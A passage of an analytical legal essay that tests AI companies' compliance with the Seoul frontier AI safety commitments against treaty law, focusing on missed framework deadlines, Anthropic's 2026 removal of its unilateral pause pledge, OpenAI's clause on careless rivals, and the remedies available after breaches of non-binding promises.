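| No framework on either list | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 6 |

Of the 16 original signatories, nine met the deadline, xAI met it with a draft, and six had still not published a qualifying framework ten months later. Of the four that joined in February 2025, Magic had published its policy the previous summer, and Nvidia was probably late, although METR may have found its document some time after it was published.

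Whether xAI met the deadline depends on whether a draft counts. The company published its draft on the day the summit opened, and wrote that it expected the policy to apply to systems not yet in development. It promised an updated version within three months, by 10 May, but published the final version on 20 August, 191 days after the summit opened. A draft that doesn't cover any model the company is building or selling can't demonstrate "how they have achieved" responsible development, as a framework is meant to do under the Seoul text. xAI is most fairly described as six months late, though it had shown some good faith by the deadline.

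Counting twelve frameworks is also generous because the total includes Cohere's. According to METR, that framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, but doesn't list biological weapons or loss of control among its threats. Some of the harms it covers are grave, but a strict reader could doubt that the document is "focused on severe risks", and could ask why METR counts it but not Samsung's framework for AI that runs on devices. METR's choice of which frameworks to count is defensible, but a critic shouldn't treat the total as if the signatories had agreed on it.

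### Did the deadline move?

Six of 16 companies missed the deadline, and no public penalty followed. Someone might argue that the signatories had come to understand the date as a target, just as the Security Council came to understand "concurring votes" to allow abstentions.

The publication dates suggest that companies did not treat the deadline as flexible. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI released an unfinished document on February 10. Companies don't usually do this for a date they consider flexible. Very few signatories published late. Most either published on time or did not publish at all, and not publishing doesn't show that a company reads "by the upcoming AI Summit" as "some time afterwards".

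Even if more companies had been late, the date would be hard to reinterpret. "Commerce" can come to include tourism, but no ordinary reading of a summit in February 2025 extends to August. Moving the date would be an amendment, and the presumption is against that. The AGORA text lets the companies' approaches evolve if they publish their reasons, but this applies to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". The deadline is in the opening sentence, outside those paragraphs.

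The governments don't seem to have accepted a later date either. On 7 February, the British government added the four new companies to its official page for the commitments. It could easily have announced an extension then, but it recorded no other change.

The newcomers, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.ai, have a better case for leniency. Nobody could reasonably expect them to write a serious framework in three days, and the governments that added them must have known this. It therefore makes sense to read their deadline as requiring a framework within a reasonable time. But METR's list still had nothing from MiniMax or 01.ai by December, and ten months is clearly long enough.

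So the original deadline did not change, and the companies that missed it broke that part of the pledge. The missing frameworks matter more than the late ones, because nobody can check the promise in paragraph IV without published thresholds.

### What the frameworks have in common

Conduct that the companies share is more helpful for interpreting the vague parts of the text. METR compared the twelve frameworks and counted how many contain each of nine elements.

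| Element | Frameworks that include it | Related part of the Seoul text |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | Paragraph III |
| Accountability | 12 | Paragraph VI |
| A process for updates | 12 | Opening clause and paragraph VI |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Paragraph III |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Paragraph II |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Paragraph IV |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Paragraph I |
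| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Paragraph IV |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | None directly |

METR's list of the threats each framework covers gives "severe risks" a more exact meaning. All twelve frameworks except Cohere's include biological weapons in some form. Ten cover cyberattacks, or eleven if Cohere's category of malware counts. Only six include AI that automates AI research, and only Google's and Nvidia's include manipulation or persuasion. A critic can therefore say with some confidence that the companies understand "severe risks" to include help with biological weapons and serious hacking. The list doesn't support a claim that every framework must cover election interference, though a company is free to include it.

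The frameworks also agree to some extent on when a biological risk becomes intolerable without safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. OpenAI refers to "novice" actors with a relevant basic background, G42 to someone with only introductory biology experience, and Magic to a non-expert who could make a viable pandemic agent. Microsoft's "high" level includes meaningful help for someone with a scientific or technical education. But the companies measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's, for instance, is the tools available in 2021.

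Still, these five frameworks share the rough idea that a model should not be released without strong safeguards once it can help someone with modest training make a known biological weapon. If another signatory set its only biological threshold at help for an expert state programme, a critic could fairly ask it to explain the difference. The shared idea is much more definite than anything in paragraph II.

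The companies' practice doesn't establish what form thresholds must take. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no thresholds based on capabilities, but the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used. The fact that nine companies chose one permitted option doesn't show that they consider the others forbidden. The International Law Commission similarly notes that the way states apply a treaty need not be the only way they consider lawful.

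Paragraph IV, the promise "not to develop or deploy" a model above the thresholds, is harder for the companies. By METR's count, only six frameworks include conditions for halting both development and deployment. Those of Amazon, Naver and xAI cover only deployment, those of Magic and Nvidia cover only development, and Cohere's covers neither. The promise clearly covers both activities, and an even split among the companies does not show a common understanding that halting either one is enough. The omissions are therefore better evidence that six companies have not fully done what paragraph IV requires than that the paragraph requires less than it appears to.

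This is all supplementary evidence at best. Eight signatories have no framework on METR's list, so they haven't taken part in the practice, and their silence doesn't show that they accept it. In a trade dispute over how to calculate anti-dumping duties, the European Communities argued that 76 members of the World Trade Organization used a different method from the United States. The panel answered that this would only show that many members had taken another approach. The European Court of Human Rights was less strict in *Loizidou v. Turkey*, where it found "practically universal agreement" despite two possible exceptions. But eight of the 20 signatories is a large minority.

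When and why a company published its framework also matters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published their first versions before the Seoul summit. Those versions show what the agreement's drafters had available, and only the later revisions can count as conduct after the agreement. A company may also publish a framework for reasons unconnected with Seoul. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. In a 1962 case about UN finances, Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice warned against reading too much into similar conduct. He doubted that states, by paying their contributions, admitted a duty to pay in every case.

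Companies can also abandon a shared reading. In *Peru v. Chile* (2014), the ICJ held that one side's clear disavowal of a practice greatly reduced the practice's significance from then on, but not for the earlier period. If several companies raise the biological thresholds in their frameworks, a critic will have less basis for calling the old level a common standard. But the old level will still be good evidence of what the companies thought intolerable when they released their earlier models.

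## Testing the excuse that circumstances have changed

A company that weakens its safety framework usually says the world has changed since it wrote the old one. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system. States have long made the same excuse, but international lawyers accept it only under narrow conditions, because anyone who regrets a promise can point to something that has changed since.

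### The conditions in Article 62

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention is a prohibition with exceptions. A state may not rely on changed circumstances to leave a treaty unless it meets all of these conditions:

1. The change is fundamental, and it has already happened.
2. The parties did not foresee it.
3. The earlier circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent to the treaty.
4. The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that remain to be performed.
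5. The change does not result from the state's own breach of the treaty, or of another international obligation it owes to one of the parties.

The conditions about consent and obligations concern why the parties agreed and what they still have to do. A state can't use the excuse against a treaty that fixes a boundary. If it meets the conditions, it may suspend the treaty instead of leaving. Under Article 65, it must notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally allow at least three months for objections.

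### Iceland, the Danube and Yugoslav wine

In 1961 Britain accepted a 12-mile fishing zone around Iceland, and Iceland agreed that either country could go to the ICJ if they disputed any further extension. Iceland later announced a 50-mile zone. When Britain brought a case, Iceland refused to appear and wrote that the agreement no longer applied, partly because fleets now fished the surrounding waters much more heavily.

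In *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1973), the Court accepted that Article 62 largely reflected customary law. A change had to make performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". The clause in dispute required Iceland to let the Court decide a case about an extension of its fishing limits. The Court found that heavier fishing had not altered that duty, and that this dispute was exactly the kind the two countries had expected.

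Hungary relied on a longer list of changes in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). It had signed a treaty with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, stopped work in 1989 over environmental fears, and announced in May 1992 that it was terminating the treaty. By then communism had collapsed in both countries, the project looked less profitable, and environmental science and law had developed.

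The ICJ rejected all of these grounds. The politics of the 1970s were somewhat relevant to the treaty but were not an essential basis for a project to produce energy, control floods and improve navigation. Lower profits did not radically transform the obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since the treaty had articles allowing the parties to take it into account. The judges added that the plea should succeed "only in exceptional cases".

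The EU's Court of Justice decided one such case, *Racke*, in 1998. The European Community had suspended its trade concessions to Yugoslavia in November 1991, when the country was at war and breaking apart. Racke, a German company that imported Yugoslav wine, had to pay full customs duty and challenged the suspension. The court held that it had been essential to the 1980 agreement behind the concessions that Yugoslavia was at peace and had institutions able to carry out the cooperation across its territory. Some trade was still possible, but the court didn't require performance to be impossible. It saw no point in continuing preferences meant to stimulate trade with a state that was falling apart.

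The Community also faced an easier test than Iceland or Hungary. The judges asked only whether it had made a manifest error in assessing the situation, whereas the ICJ decided for itself whether the conditions were met. *Racke* therefore gives little support to anyone whose circumstances have changed less than Yugoslavia's had.

### When others break the deal, or the text allows a change

Companies that blame their rivals may be relying on a different excuse, another party's breach. Article 60 lets a state suspend or end a treaty if another party commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty has many parties, one state normally can't do this alone. It may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender if the breach specially affects it. It may also suspend its own performance more generally under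 treaties, such as those on disarmament, where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others.

An AI company might argue that disarmament is a good analogy for a race between developers, but Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only to breaches by a party. DeepSeek never agreed to the Seoul commitments, so it cannot break them by releasing a model without safeguards.

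The excuse would be doubtful even if the rival were a signatory. Article 60 exempts provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, since those people did not commit the breach. The public is in a similar position under a safety pledge. If one signatory released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a second one from another signatory would only add to the danger.

Hungary tried this excuse as well. Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the Danube without Hungary's consent but hadn't yet done so when Hungary terminated the treaty with six days' notice. The ICJ held that the termination was premature.

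A party doesn't need either excuse if the text allows it to leave or change its obligations. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, a state may withdraw if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and describe the events. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice. A party that relies on such a clause has to be judged by whether it followed the clause, and Article 62 is irrelevant.

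### Revoking a declaration

Under Guiding Principle 10 of the ILC's 2006 text, a state may not "arbitrarily" revoke a unilateral declaration that legally binds it. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far those to whom the state owed the obligations relied on them, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

The principle draws on *Nuclear Tests*, where the ICJ refused to read into France's promise "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". *Nicaragua v. United States* (1984) also supports the factor about specific terms. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in a 1946 declaration that it could end with six months' notice. Three days before Nicaragua sued, the United States tried to exclude disputes with Central American states, effective immediately. The Court held the United States to the six-month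 notice period.

Changed circumstances are only one factor in judging whether a state can fairly revoke a declaration, whereas they are the only ground for leaving a treaty under Article 62. A state might therefore fairly revoke a declaration on weaker grounds than it would need to leave a treaty, if it had reserved the right to revoke and few people had relied on the declaration.

Whether any such limit applies to agreements that were never binding is an open question for Forteau's project. On the American view, no rules govern withdrawal from a political undertaking, so no limit would apply. A critic of a company doesn't need to settle this, because anyone who makes a serious public promise, legally binding or not, should have a reason for dropping it and should consider who relied on it.

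### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was in force when the company agreed to the Seoul commitments. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, likewise describes the original pledge as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready.

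Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It supports the stricter industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

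In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It defines these for now as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

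This leaves out the case where a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic did not promise to delay in that situation, and it gave the same situation as its main reason for rewriting the policy. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it had found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place without help from others.

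### Anthropic's reasons against the five conditions

Anthropic did not claim that Article 62 excused it, and didn't have to, because it had always reserved the right to amend the policy. But the article's conditions are useful for testing whether events forced the change or the company simply changed its mind about its promise.

Anthropic's main reason fails because the change it feared had not happened. The company wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. A company can't treat a race it merely expects as a change that has occurred, just as Hungary could not rely on a diversion that Czechoslovakia had only prepared. The political change is better evidence of changed circumstances. Joe Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, and Donald Trump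 revoked it in January 2025.

Anthropic had also foreseen most of these problems. In 2026, it said it had recognised when writing the policy that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, but had hoped that governments would help by then. In the 2023 version of the policy, Anthropic called evaluations for dangerous capabilities "fundamentally difficult" and acknowledged disagreements about which threats mattered.

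A footnote in the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to lower a model's safety level if, for example, society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. But it excluded the effects of other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic wrote that if other models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it "acceptable for ours to". Anthropic had therefore already considered and rejected the excuse it later used.

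The one exception was for an extreme emergency. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would fall far short of that description.

By May 2025 Anthropic had changed its position on rivals. Under a footnote in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements if another developer posed a serious risk to the world by passing a capability threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards. The reason given is that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The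 changelog published with version 3.0 covers every revision since 2023 but doesn't mention this reversal.

The footnote weakens any claim that Anthropic was surprised, but it also helps the company, because anyone who read version 2.2 closely knew that the pledge was no longer absolute. Still, the footnote allowed lower safeguards only once a rival had acted, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the general pledge without claiming that a rival had done so.

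It is also unclear whether government help was an essential basis of the 2023 pledge. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic could have made its policy conditional on others adopting equivalent ones, and that the text read as unconditional. That seems right for the first version. Anthropic's account of its original hopes is believable, but the company published it when it had a policy change to defend. The ICJ gave no weight to the intentions that Bahrain's foreign minister described after signing the Doha minutes, and hopes disclosed two years later deserve similar caution.

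Anthropic has a better argument that the remaining obligations have been transformed. A pause of a few months to finish a security upgrade is very different from a halt of unknown length while competitors continue. The announcement cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that meeting SL5, its highest standard for protecting model weights, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

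Yet Anthropic had promised to pause precisely when it could not meet the safeguards. In 2023 it warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, and it planned for an "extended delay". By the reasoning in *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, the duty was the same in 2026, though it was more likely to apply and would probably be more burdensome. The RAND example is also less relevant than it looks, because even version 3.0's recommendations for the most dangerous capabilities refer to security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower than in that example. The company also said it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

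The ambiguity of the tests is an even weaker reason, because the old policy already provided for it. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The company says it did this. As with the environmental articles in the Danube treaty, it is hard to call a problem an unforeseen change when the text already covers it.

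The condition about a party's own breach does not prevent Anthropic from citing changed circumstances. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses that it disclosed in October 2024, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and tests that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. None of these lapses caused the political climate or the competition. A critic might say that Anthropic helped to start the race by building frontier models, but building them did not break a promise.

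The excuse therefore fails under Article 62, mainly because Anthropic had foreseen the problems and the worst of them had not arrived.

### Was the change arbitrary?

The factors in Guiding Principle 10 suit a company's own framework better and are more favorable to Anthropic. The 2023 text required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Nothing suggests that Anthropic skipped this procedure. However, the company wrote in 2023 that it expected most updates to be incremental, and it describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite".

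Anthropic gave almost no notice. In version 2.2, it had promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect", but it announced version 3.0 on the day the policy took effect. It may have technically kept that promise by publishing a few hours early. The new version allows publication on the effective date. The three months in Article 65 are meant to give others time to object, but nobody outside Anthropic had a real chance to do so while the old pledge was still in force.

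Reliance is harder to judge. According to GovAI, frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. But legislators mostly took up the idea that developers should publish a framework and follow it, and Anthropic's change doesn't undo those laws. The pledge to pause may have led some employees to join and some officials to worry less about the company. They would have a fair complaint, though it is difficult to prove how many there were or what they gave up.

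Anthropic also explained the change at length and made it before the higher levels applied. It could have kept the pledge and quietly defined ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but it wrote that it had rejected this option because doing so would undermine the policy's intended spirit. A company that expects to break a promise treats people better by admitting it early than by weakening the definitions.

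So Anthropic did not revoke its promise arbitrarily. It can fairly claim that it changed its policy openly because it no longer believed in pausing alone, but not that events excused it from keeping the promise.

Later amendments haven't restored the pledge. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. Anthropic always had that freedom, and having it doesn't commit the company to pausing. The table of contents in version 3.4, from July 2026, still lists the appendix on competitors.

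### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with "high" or "critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. These are the two capability levels at which OpenAI requires special protection. The December 2023 version had no such exception. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

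The two companies have now written four different rules about careless rivals.

| Policy | When the company may relax its safeguards | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI can help to stop it | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
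| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No specific event is required, and a promise to delay applies only in the two situations in the appendix | Keep its baseline protections and explain its decisions in regular risk reports |

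Like the withdrawal clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, OpenAI's clause specifies an event in advance and sets conditions for responding to it. OpenAI doesn't have to show that a rival broke a promise, as Article 60 of the Vienna Convention would require, or that the event was unforeseen. But because OpenAI has foreseen the event and decided how to respond, it could hardly ignore its own conditions later and claim that a careless rival had fundamentally changed the circumstances.

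Adding the clause did not by itself lower any safeguard. Whether OpenAI could use it fairly would depend mostly on the condition about overall risk. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Anyone can copy those weights, and nobody can recall them, so a second source of the same help might add little risk. If the rival offers the model only through its own website, it can fix the problem or shut off access, but a second unprotected model would still provide the same help.

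If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet the requirement to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI makes every judgement itself, including whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, although it promised to share information to support its claim to be more protective. A critic should first ask for the evidence on overall risk.

Anthropic's 2026 policy has some stronger procedures for this kind of argument. If the company relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to existing danger, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. The company must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it did to encourage regulation. These procedures govern how Anthropic explains a decision to continue, but they don't specify when it would have to stop.

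### What the Seoul text allows to evolve

A company has the right to amend its own framework, but an amendment may still be inconsistent with what the company promised at Seoul. The evolution clause, which AGORA reproduces in full, first refers to "the evolving state of the science". It then allows the companies' approaches to meeting the three outcomes, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if the companies publish their reasons.

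Read literally, this wording covers everything, including the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a model above the thresholds. A company could drop that promise as long as it explained why. The text would still have meaning, because companies would have to follow the paragraphs or justify departing from them. British company law has used a similar "comply or explain" system for corporate governance since the 1990s, so the drafters could sensibly have wanted one.

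The rest of the wording suggests a narrower meaning. The clause allows each company's approach "to meeting" the outcomes to evolve, but not the outcomes themselves. Under Outcome 1, companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". A new kind of test or a better-drafted threshold can be another way of meeting that outcome, but it is hard to see how releasing a model with severe risks that the company cannot control could be one.

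Paragraph VI also supports this, because the companies promise in it to "adhere to the commitments outlined in I-V", and a commitment is more than a current approach. "Evolve" also usually means to develop from an earlier form, which fits revising a threshold better than abandoning it. If a company could remove the limit by publishing a blog post, the words "commit not to" in paragraph IV would add little.

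The clause's opening reference to science also limits it. The drafters plainly wanted a company to respond if it discovered that its tests measure the wrong thing or that a safeguard doesn't work. Competitors' behaviour and the political mood in Washington aren't scientific developments. A reader should take the opening phrase into account when deciding what the clause is for, even though the phrase may only explain why the clause exists and not list the permitted reasons for using it.

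On balance, the narrower reading is better. Under it, a company may change its thresholds, tests, safeguards and procedures if it explains why, but it must keep a limit. The literal reading is still defensible, and it would probably prevail if the Seoul text were a set of unilateral declarations, because doubts about the scope of such declarations are resolved in favour of the party that made them.

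### Did either company break its Seoul promise?

OpenAI's clause seems compatible with the Seoul text. Paragraph II concerns severe risks "posed by a model", and a company may base its thresholds on "other relevant risk factors" besides capabilities. A threshold could therefore be based on how much danger a model adds to what already exists. The main difficulty is that paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined" thresholds, which a company can't keep resetting whenever a rival behaves badly. OpenAI did at least define in advance the rule for adjusting its safeguards. If it used the clause without meeting its conditions, or let overall risk rise past its thresholds, it would break its own framework and probably the Seoul commitment.

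Anthropic's change is harder to defend. Paragraph IV calls for processes under which a company continues "only if" it judges that the remaining risks would stay below its thresholds. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is a different test, because a company could decide that the benefits outweigh a risk well above any threshold. The policy sets thresholds and recommends safeguards for them, but outside the two situations in the appendix, it doesn't commit Anthropic to stop if it can't meet those recommendations.

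Anthropic can answer by relying on the literal reading of the evolution clause, and it has clearly met the duty to publish reasons. It can also argue, like OpenAI, that the Seoul text allows it to consider how much its models add to the overall danger. But unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not require in version 3.0 that the added danger be small. It has to discuss its competitors and explain its reasoning, and then its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. The board and the trust must also approve if the comparison with rivals plays a major role.

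On the narrower reading, Anthropic's framework has fallen short of paragraph IV since February 2026. Rewriting the policy left a gap in the framework, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic released an intolerably dangerous model. To show that more serious breach, a critic would need to identify a model that Anthropic developed or deployed even though it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

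Version 2.2 included a statement that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments. Anthropic left that statement out of version 3.0 and did not say whether it thought the Seoul promise still required it to stop in the extreme case. It could remove much of the doubt by naming at least one level of risk at which it would stop regardless of what its competitors did.

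## Working out what follows from a breach

Anthropic's framework arguably no longer meets paragraph IV of the Seoul text, and xAI published its framework six months late. Neither company owes anyone compensation, and nobody can force them to comply by citing the pledge alone. The same is true when a state breaks a political commitment, but other states still have ways to respond.

### What other states may do

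The ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the consequences of breaking international law. A state that breaches an international obligation must stop and make full reparation, for example by paying compensation. If it refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would break its own obligations to the offender if they were not a response to the breach. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must aim to bring the offender back into compliance and may not involve force.

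The United States used this defence in a 1978 arbitration with France. Pan Am wanted to move its Paris-bound passengers to a smaller aircraft in London, and France refused to let them disembark in Paris. The US government then moved to stop French flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators held that Pan Am had been entitled to switch aircraft and that the American response was not clearly disproportionate.

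None of this applies to a political commitment, because breaking one does not breach a legal obligation. If one state breaks a nonbinding promise and another suspends a treaty in response, the second state may be the only one that has broken the law.

The second state may still use retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts such as cutting voluntary aid, cancelling a visit or ending talks on a trade deal. It doesn't have to prove a breach first, because these acts would be lawful without one.

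States sometimes cross this line. When Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, Ronald Reagan accused its government of breaking its commitments under the UN Charter and the Helsinki accords. The United States stopped some food shipments and export credit insurance for Poland, which it had no duty to provide. But it and several allies also suspended the Polish airline's landing rights immediately, ignoring the procedures in their aviation treaties. A breach of the Helsinki Final Act could justify stopping the shipments and insurance but not suspending the landing rights, because that required a breach of binding law.

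### Whether reliance can change the answer

Estoppel prevents a party from going back on a clear position that another party has relied on to its detriment. It doesn't require an intention to be legally bound, so it might apply to political commitments. Schachter's 1977 article gives the example of governments that make a gentlemen's agreement on how to share out the seats of an international body, then hold an election on that basis. Since the others had followed the agreement, one of those governments could hardly challenge the result.

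The ICJ has set demanding conditions for estoppel. In *Cameroon v. Nigeria*, it required a state to have made its position consistently and fully clear, and the other side to have changed its own position to its detriment or suffered some prejudice. In 2018, Bolivia argued that decades of Chilean statements about access to the sea obliged Chile to negotiate, but it failed to meet the second condition because it had not shown that relying on those statements had harmed it.

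Bolivia also claimed a legitimate expectation that Chile would negotiate. The Court replied that this idea appears in disputes between foreign investors and states, under treaties that promise investors fair and equitable treatment, and that its use there does not show that general international law protects such expectations.

The Inter-American Juridical Committee's survey doesn't rule out estoppel. As Forteau pointed out, some of the governments surveyed denied only binding effects. A government can believe that an agreement creates no obligations and still accept that a party may lose the right to contradict what it said.

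Forteau insists that his project should not turn nonbinding agreements into binding ones, and he cites a warning by the scholar Jiménez García against legal techniques that work as "Trojan horses" against the signatories' intentions. Estoppel would be such a technique if it let a state demand full performance of a promise that both sides had agreed was not legally binding. It is easier to defend in a case like Schachter's, where it only protects what others have already done.

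American courts are more willing than English ones to enforce a promise that someone relied on. They may do so if the promisor should have expected someone to act on the promise, someone did, and enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. For example, a testing organisation might hire staff because a company promised it access to a particular model. English law mostly lets people use such a promise as a defence, not as grounds to sue. In either country, someone who merely felt reassured by the Seoul commitments would have a very weak claim.

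### Reputation as the main sanction

Since legal remedies are mostly unavailable, the main consequence of breaking a political commitment is that others trust the state less. Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, developed the best-known theory of this in *How International Law Works* (2008). A state with a good record gets better terms in later agreements, because its partners need fewer safeguards against cheating. A breach puts those better terms at risk. The damage depends on how serious the breach was, what reasons the state had for it, how much others know about it and how clear the commitment was.

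Guzman's theory also helps explain why states choose soft law. Breaking a nonbinding promise damages a state's reputation less than breaking a treaty does. A company that calls its pledge voluntary gets some of the same protection.

In *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009), Rachel Brewster, another American law professor, questioned how much reputation constrains governments. One difficulty is whose reputation suffers. If observers blame the government of the day, its successor starts with a clean record. If they blame the state, the leaders who broke the promise may have left office before the damage is felt. George Downs and Michael Jones had argued in 2002 that states have several reputations, so a state that breaks environmental promises may still be trusted as a military ally.

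These criticisms apply only partly to companies. The founders of an AI company may run it for longer than most governments last and often own shares, so they have more reason than a politician to care about its future reputation. But a company can have several reputations too. A customer may distrust its promises about catastrophic risk and still trust it to deliver working software on time.

Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested part of the mechanism in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022). Their survey experiments asked national samples of Americans about the Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on social pressure because it has no penalties. They randomly varied what respondents read to isolate the effect of criticism from other countries, and found that it increased public support for complying with the agreement.

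This is good evidence that criticism can make a breach more politically damaging. It is weaker evidence that criticism changes what governments do, since answering a survey question takes little effort and complying may be expensive. The finding is also hard to apply to companies, because voters can remove a government that ignores them, whereas most people who disapprove of an AI company have no vote in it and may not be customers.

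### Procedures that make a breach visible

A breach that nobody notices doesn't damage a state's reputation, so states often attach a review procedure to promises they don't want to enforce in court. The Helsinki states held their first follow-up meeting in Belgrade from October 1977 to March 1978. Arthur Goldberg, who led the American delegation, criticised the Soviet bloc's treatment of particular dissidents. The final document did not mention human rights, because it needed the agreement of every state, including those under criticism. But the participants agreed to meet again, and the next meeting, in Madrid, lasted nearly three years.

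The procedure later became stronger, although the promises were still not made into a treaty. From 1989, participating states had to answer one another's questions about human rights cases. In 1991 they agreed to expert missions, which a group of states could sometimes send without the consent of the state concerned. Forty-five states used this mechanism in March 2022, with Ukraine's support, to examine abuses after Russia's invasion.

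The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but it similarly combines firm procedures with flexible promises. Each country sets its own emissions target and must take measures aimed at achieving it, but doesn't have to succeed. Countries must report on their progress every two years, though the poorest countries and small islands have more discretion. Technical experts review the reports, and other governments can then ask questions. A compliance committee can look into missing reports, but it can't impose penalties.

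| Commitment | What participants disclose | Who examines it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act | Answers to other states' criticism and questions | The other participating states | Public criticism or an expert mission |
| Paris Agreement | A report every two years | Technical experts, then other governments | Questions and recommendations |
| Seoul commitments | Public reports on implementation, with exceptions | Nobody in particular | Nothing specified |
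| White House Accord | Reports from internal and external auditors | A committee of each company's own board | Repairs overseen by the committee |

Under the Seoul commitments, as under the Paris Agreement, each participant sets its own limits and reports on them. But the Seoul text lacks the Paris Agreement's common timetable and outside review. METR's lists partly make up for this, though METR can't require a company to answer its questions. The two governments could keep the promises non-binding and still add a yearly meeting where signatories explain missing or weakened frameworks.

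The Accord provides more scrutiny than Seoul does, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, the auditors report to the board committee, not to the public. If the reports stay private, they may help a company fix a problem without helping anyone else judge whether it kept its word.

### What people may do about a company

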